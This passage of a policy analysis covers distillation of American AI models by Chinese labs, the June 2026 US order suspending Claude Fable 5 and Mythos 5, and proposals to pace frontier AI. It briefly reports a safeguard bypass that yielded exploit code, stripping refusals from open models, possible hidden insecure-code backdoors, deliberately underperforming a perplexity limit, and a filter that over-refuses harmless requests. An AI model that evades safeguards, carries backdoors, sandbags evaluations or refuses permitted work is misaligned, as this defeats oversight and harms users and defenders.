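| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

OpenAI has made similar accusations. In February it told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access limits, according to Just Security, and in September it accused Moonshot of distilling models (Ruberry 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). On 8 September three American security agencies named six Chinese companies in a joint warning and described distillation as a critical part of China's industrial policy for AI, CyberScoop reports. China's commerce ministry called the allegations groundless and said that developers everywhere, including American ones,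 use distillation (Chen and Li 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). In July Beijing had accused American companies of training on Chinese models (Deccan Chronicle 2026, *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples*).

Few dispute that Chinese labs distil American models, but how much they gain is less certain. Anthropic, which supports chip export controls, says the labs' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. It argues that this progress is therefore not evidence that the controls have failed.

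The AI researcher Nathan Lambert is more sceptical and doubts that distillation was crucial. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, his response to the February accusations, estimates that Moonshot and MiniMax collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, far more than the 20 billion in one training set for Olmo 3, an open American model he worked on. But the best models now learn largely by reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting tasks and getting feedback, and another model's answers can't replace those attempts. A lab without good training methods for some skill, such as operating software tools, can still gain a great deal quickly from distillation.

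Lambert judged DeepSeek's gain negligible because Anthropic had reported only 150,000 exchanges. Anthropic's later count for DeepSeek is about eighty times as high, so that judgment no longer holds. At his rate of 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would total 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens. Some of that would not be training text, since Alibaba also used Claude to help with its own research and engineering.

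In an Anthropic experiment, a model trained on Claude's full reasoning, the working it writes out before answering, scored 80.4% on a standard test of fixing software bugs, while one trained on summaries of that reasoning scored 71.8% (许 (2026), in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*). Hiding the full reasoning therefore reduces what a distiller gains. Measuring the distiller's overall gain would also require the score of the same model without any of Claude's output.

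ByteDance offers a rough comparison. *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company's founder forbade researchers to distil rivals' models in 2023 and accepted slower progress as a result. Anthropic has not accused ByteDance of distilling its models. The founder evidently expected distillation to help, but we can't tell from one company's decision how much it would have helped.

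### Stopping the harvest

If distillation matters as much as Anthropic believes, a tighter block would also slow the improvement of Chinese substitutes. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, similarly suggested in April 2026 that the abilities of distilled models may not last as American companies get better at detecting distillation (Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026)). Lambert thinks that fully preventing distillation is almost impossible while companies sell API access to their best models.

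Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that new methods have cut the data distillers collect from Claude by about 90 to 99%. The company has restricted access to Claude's reasoning, trained filters to catch attempts to extract it, and banned tens of thousands of accounts. It also turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic. Giving up that revenue makes the claim more credible, but only Anthropic can measure the reduction.

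The figure covers only Claude, and distillers can move to another American model. Zhipu tried to copy the hacking skills of Claude Fable, Anthropic's strongest generally available model, and gave up because of the model's safeguards. Its researchers then switched to an older Claude model and to another American company's best model, which they judged less well protected.

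## Limits on the most capable American models, and the open-weight alternatives

Anthropic chose to block users in China, but in June 2026 the US government ordered it to refuse service to foreigners everywhere. The order covered Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, then the company's newest models, and made them unavailable to nearly everyone, including Americans, for about two and a half weeks. Customers could use older American models or open-weight models, the best of them Chinese, which anyone can download and run. Nobody can switch off a downloaded model, so limiting American companies withholds only the capabilities that downloadable models don't yet have.

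### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They are the same underlying model, but Fable 5, meant for general use, came with filters that block dangerous requests, especially about hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to selected partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for defending computer systems.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) records that the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on 12 June. The order, from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, required a licence for Anthropic to give any foreign national access to either model, in any country, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement applied even to Anthropic's own foreign employees in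 the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone that night. Its older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, kept working.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes two legal grounds for the order. A 2018 law lets the Commerce Department put interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets BIS tell one company that it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Lutnick used that regulation to cover citizens of every foreign country.

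It was also doubtful that using a model counts as an export. Fable's users send it questions and receive answers, but the model stays on the servers. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had held that using software over the internet is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) finds the legal framework at least plausible, but notes that the House of Representatives passed a bill in January to give the government power over remote access. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls the legal backing "novel and uncertain". On 23 June, a customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, and the government lifted it a week later.

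The two sides also disagreed about the danger. Amazon researchers had found a way round some of Fable's safeguards. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, described the result as close to a working cyber weapon and said that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers had got Fable to identify some software flaws and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. Anthropic then gave the same work to weaker models. Several, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and every model Anthropic tested could write the exploit.

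If those tests are right, the order could not have kept that ability from anyone. Anthropic had an interest in the result, though, and a more powerful bypass might have released abilities that only the underlying Mythos model has. On 18 June, four members of Congress asked Lutnick whether other models, including open-weight ones, could do the same things and whether the department had tested them by the same standard (Members of Congress, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks and that BIS had not needed a review by other departments.

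Lutnick relaxed the order on 26 June, allowing certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5 again, including their foreign employees. He lifted it entirely on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on future models, and Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the controls (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Anthropic also trained a new filter that, in more than 99% of cases, blocks the technique Amazon found. The filter also makes Fable refuse harmless programming requests more often.

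### What customers did without Fable and Mythos

Fable had been on sale for three days, so few companies can have built much on it. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), advised clients to find every tool that called the two models and disable or reroute it. Nobody has published a count of where the requests went. Opus 4.8 was probably the most common substitute, because customers could switch to it without finding a new supplier. Most customers could not use OpenAI's newest model, GPT-5.6, because OpenAI limited it to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request in late June.

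The most detailed usage data come from OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), a self-published study, collected OpenRouter's traffic data for June. The table gives the study's totals and shares, with volumes in trillions of tokens.

| Week in June 2026 | All models | Anthropic | Anthropic's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–8, before the launch | 24 | 4.6 | 19.1% |
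| 9–15, launch and order | 29 | 6.0 | 20.7% |
| 16–22 | 32 | 5.7 | 17.7% |
| 23–29 | 32 | 5.6 | 17.6% |

According to the study, Anthropic's lost share went mainly to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from China's Zhipu that grew from nothing to 6.7% of traffic in two weeks. That 6.7% seems to exclude the older GLM-5.1, which is included in the study's daily figures. Combined traffic for the two models rose from about 0.4 trillion tokens a week to 2.3 trillion.

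Most of that rise cannot have been lost Anthropic business. Anthropic would have handled about 0.5 trillion more tokens in the last week of June if it had kept its share from before the launch, and about 1 trillion more if it had kept its launch-week share. Even if all those tokens went to Zhipu, they would account for a quarter to a half of its gain. Zhipu announced GLM-5.2 the day after the order, according to South China Morning Post's *Zhipu AI's stock rockets after Chinese firm makes GLM-5.2 open source*, and developers like to try a cheap new model, so some of those tokens would have gone to Zhipu without the order. OpenRouter's users are also unusually willing to switch. The four most-used models there already came from Chinese companies in the week of the order, according to Gordon (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*.

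American businesses barely changed which AI suppliers they paid. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis*, based on the payment company's spending records, found that 43.5% of them paid Anthropic in July, up 1.1 percentage points from June. *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* put the share at 43.8% in August. In July, about 6% of businesses using AI paid for platforms that host open models, up only 0.2 points. First-time buyers were still choosing American companies.

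The order slowed Anthropic's growth somewhat in June, according to *Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users* (Hammond, 2026), but revenue recovered to an annual rate of $65 billion in July, from $47 billion in May. Analysts and investors told Hammond that price and performance now mattered more to customers than political risk. A month after Fable's return, it accounted for only 6% of the tokens businesses bought from Anthropic, largely because it was so expensive. Most of these businesses had therefore lost little in June that an older model could not replace.

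Foreign governments may have taken the lesson more seriously, since Washington wanted to be able to deny them access. Some European lawmakers called the order a "kill switch" and argued that the European Union needed its own AI. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted by Gordon, expected companies and governments to look at models from Mistral in France, Cohere in Canada and Chinese developers. No published data show whether anyone acted on these predictions.

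Losing Mythos was more serious for its few users. Institutions in about 15 countries, including Japan and South Korea, had access to it to find security flaws. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the withdrawal weakened allies' cyber defences. Japan suggested it might turn to OpenAI instead. Selected American organisations got Mythos 5 back on 26 June, but Anthropic was still negotiating access for its wider group of partners, including those abroad, when the controls ended. The order therefore briefly reduced what Mythos's defensive users could do, whereas most Fable users had a substitute the same evening.

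### Models that nobody can withdraw

One letter removed Fable and Mythos within hours because they run on servers that Anthropic and its cloud partners control. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls work only where there is a physical chokepoint, and that software has none. The June order is evidence against that claim for models that a company runs itself, because the servers acted as a chokepoint, though a clumsy one.

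The argument is right about open-weight models. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, anyone can copy them. The developer can't recall the copies, see what people ask them, or refuse a user. Zhipu released GLM-5.2 under a licence that lets anyone modify it and offer it to others. BIS could not have stopped the release with a letter like the one it sent Anthropic, because American export rules exempt widely published software, and Zhipu is a Chinese company in any case.

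Safeguards are also easier to remove from open-weight models. The filter that Anthropic added after the order runs on the company's servers, where users cannot change it. Someone who downloads a model can run it without any filter, and can retrain it if it refuses a request. The developer may not have trained it to refuse at all. When the British and American governments' testing institutes examined Kimi K3, a newer Moonshot model, it helped to develop exploits and attack networks without refusing, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

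The largest open-weight models need expensive chips, which are scarce in China, so many users rent access from a hosting company. A host can turn away customers, monitor requests and shut down an attacker's account. But any company with enough chips can host the same model, so a refused customer can move to another host without any loss of quality.

### How many months behind

Testers express the gap between open and closed models in months by finding the closed model that an open one matches and counting the time between the two releases. Epoch AI does this with an index that merges many benchmarks. CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, uses its own combined measure, reported in Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) gave models 70 narrow hacking tasks, with five attempts at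 each, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports results on an index of hacking tests.

| Ability | Source | Open-weight model | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | Digital Watch, on CAISI's test of April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | about 8 |
| General | Epoch AI, May 2026 | Average of the best since January | 4 |
| Hacking | UK AISI, July 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 5 |
| Hacking | UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 4 |
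| Hacking | Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 |

Estimates of how far V4 trails the frontier depend heavily on the choice of tests. DeepSeek itself put the model three to six months behind. Gordon ranks it level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which came out only one or two months before it. Government test results are probably more reliable, since public benchmarks may overstate the abilities of Chinese models. CAISI (2026) also found that GLM-5.2, probably the best open-weight model when it appeared, was behind the American frontier.

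It is unclear whether the gap in hacking ability between open and closed models is closing. UK AISI measured it at six to ten months in 2025, so its 2026 figures suggest that open models were catching up. Epoch's later figure is higher, but it comes from different tests, and closed models may have jumped ahead in the meantime.

A gap of a few months can still be a large difference in ability. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found the Chinese model significantly below the newest American ones. In one exercise, models tried to work through a simulated company network step by step until they had stolen its data. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* gives the average number of steps:

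| Model | Average steps completed |
|---|---|
| Leading American models | 28.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 17 |
| GLM-5.2 | 11 |

Kimi K3 got about 60% as far as the American models, but that figure overstates its relative ability, because the later steps take longer and need more specialist knowledge. The testers still judged it able to attack small, poorly defended company systems on its own once given initial access. An attacker who targets small firms with unpatched software may do just as well with Kimi K3, but one trying to break into a well-defended bank would be much worse off without the American model.

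A perfectly enforced limit on closed models could keep an ability out of general circulation for roughly the number of months shown in these tables. If Anthropic offers an ability only to vetted defenders, and an open model matches it six months later, the defenders have six months to fix flaws before attackers can use it. That helps with flaws that companies can patch quickly, but much less with hospital equipment or industrial machinery that owners rarely update. The delay could grow if American companies succeed in curbing distillation, or shrink if labs elsewhere catch up on their own.

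### Attackers and American companies turn to open models

On 24 November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attackers had combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to closed models. The agency considered the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not new in kind, and thought that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

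This is evidence that limits on the leading American models don't stop ordinary attacks. It is weak evidence about the abilities the June order was meant to contain, because the attackers apparently hadn't needed them. Many would have chosen a cheap model anyway, since in June DeepSeek's V4 Pro cost $3.48 per million output tokens and Fable 5 cost $50.

Law-abiding companies have similar reasons to use open models. On 20 November the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026) summarises it. The chairs found that both start-ups and large companies were adopting the models because they are cheap, easy to customise and good enough. They named Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash and the maker of the programming tool Cursor.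 They called the trend a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years.

A few well-known users don't show how widespread the practice is. Ramp's 6% is a rough indication, since it includes platforms that also host American and European open models and misses companies that run models on their own machines. The Standard's *A new inexpensive Chinese AI model is catching up with Anthropic, OpenAI* quotes the analyst Poe Zhao, who expects "partial routing, not overnight replacement", meaning companies will send some of their work to the Chinese model and keep the rest where it is. Banks and other regulated businesses have been slow to use Chinese models at all.

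A Chinese open-weight model also poses a different security risk from a Chinese camera, which may send pictures to its maker. A downloaded model running on an American server sends nothing to China unless somebody builds a connection. The remaining worry is that its maker might have trained it to behave badly in rare circumstances, for example by writing subtly insecure code, which would be very hard to detect.

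### Proposals to bind several suppliers

The June order applied to one company, and its customers could turn to others. An executive order of 2 June, by contrast, invites all American developers to show their strongest models to the government for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. The scheme is voluntary, but Kessler reminded developers in July that BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow it. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee, objected that the administration was making major policy through private letters to individual companies instead of rules that apply equally to all.

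Three proposals from November 2026 would go further. Dario Amodei of Anthropic set out a plan for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits among themselves, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). The House chairs want to keep Chinese open-weight models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

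| Proposal | Who is bound | Who is left out | How compliance would be checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's legislation | Frontier developers under American law | Developers abroad, including the makers of Chinese open models | Outside tests and evaluators working inside the companies |
| Altman and Brockman's agreed limits | Developers that join | Developers that do not | A shared measure of ability, possibly perplexity |
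| House chairs' procurement bar | Federal contractors and operators of sensitive infrastructure | Other American companies, buyers abroad and criminals | Probably contractors' own declarations, as with banned cameras |

Amodei's plan would require risk assessments and let the government block risky training. Developers would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build its successor. Amodei opposes a general pause. In June, before the order against Anthropic, he called for a government power to block dangerous releases after a third-party assessment, with protection against political favouritism. Lutnick's letter offered Anthropic neither a third-party assessment nor protection against favouritism.

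David Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026), meaning that established companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. Amodei's side can reply that the waiting period would most burden the companies with the strongest models, including Anthropic. That reply works well for the waiting period but less well for testing and paperwork, which cost a small developer proportionally more. Exempting developers well behind the frontier would address much of the objection.

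Competition from abroad is a harder problem, because American law cannot make Chinese developers such as Moonshot wait. If American companies lost a full 90 days with each new generation of models while Chinese developers lost none, two generations would use up a six-month lead. In practice the lead would shrink by less, because American companies could keep selling the new model and continue other research during the wait, and Chinese developers who learn from American models would have less to copy. But a rule that imposed such a wait several times a year would also need a way to slow developers outside the United States.

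Altman and Brockman want companies to agree on a series of limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company could pass each limit only after showing that its safeguards were adequate. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. The agreement would not need a new law. Companies from any country could join, so it could in principle include the Chinese developers that an American statute does not cover. It would not bind companies that stayed out, and competitors that agree to hold back their products may also face antitrust problems.

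OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested measuring models by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and gives a probability to each next token before seeing it. Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to the correct tokens, so a model that gives every correct token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and lower is better. An outside tester could calculate it from any text that the model had not seen in training, without having to decide which abilities are dangerous.

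Jared Kaplan of Anthropic responded on 4 December with the company's own figures and an offer to collaborate, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. A company could, for instance, train its model to predict the test passages badly to stay under the limit. He also warned that the measure would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at hacking while hardly changing its predictions of ordinary text. Supporters could reply that the limits are meant to evolve and that testers could add direct tests of hacking and other skills. These tests would make the limits more meaningful, but companies would then have to agree on several contested tests instead of one number.

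A contractor that switches from GLM to an American model has done what the House chairs want, as with the American ban on Hikvision and Dahua cameras. Companies will object to the cost and to giving up models that are better than the American open ones. The chairs' answer is to build up American open models, which would help contractors but take time.

Enforcement would be harder than with cameras, where purchasing officers already failed to spot relabelled products. A software company can retrain a Chinese model, rename it and build it into a product, and the contractor who buys the product may never learn where the model came from. The attackers that Britain's cyber agency described would be unaffected because they have no federal contracts.
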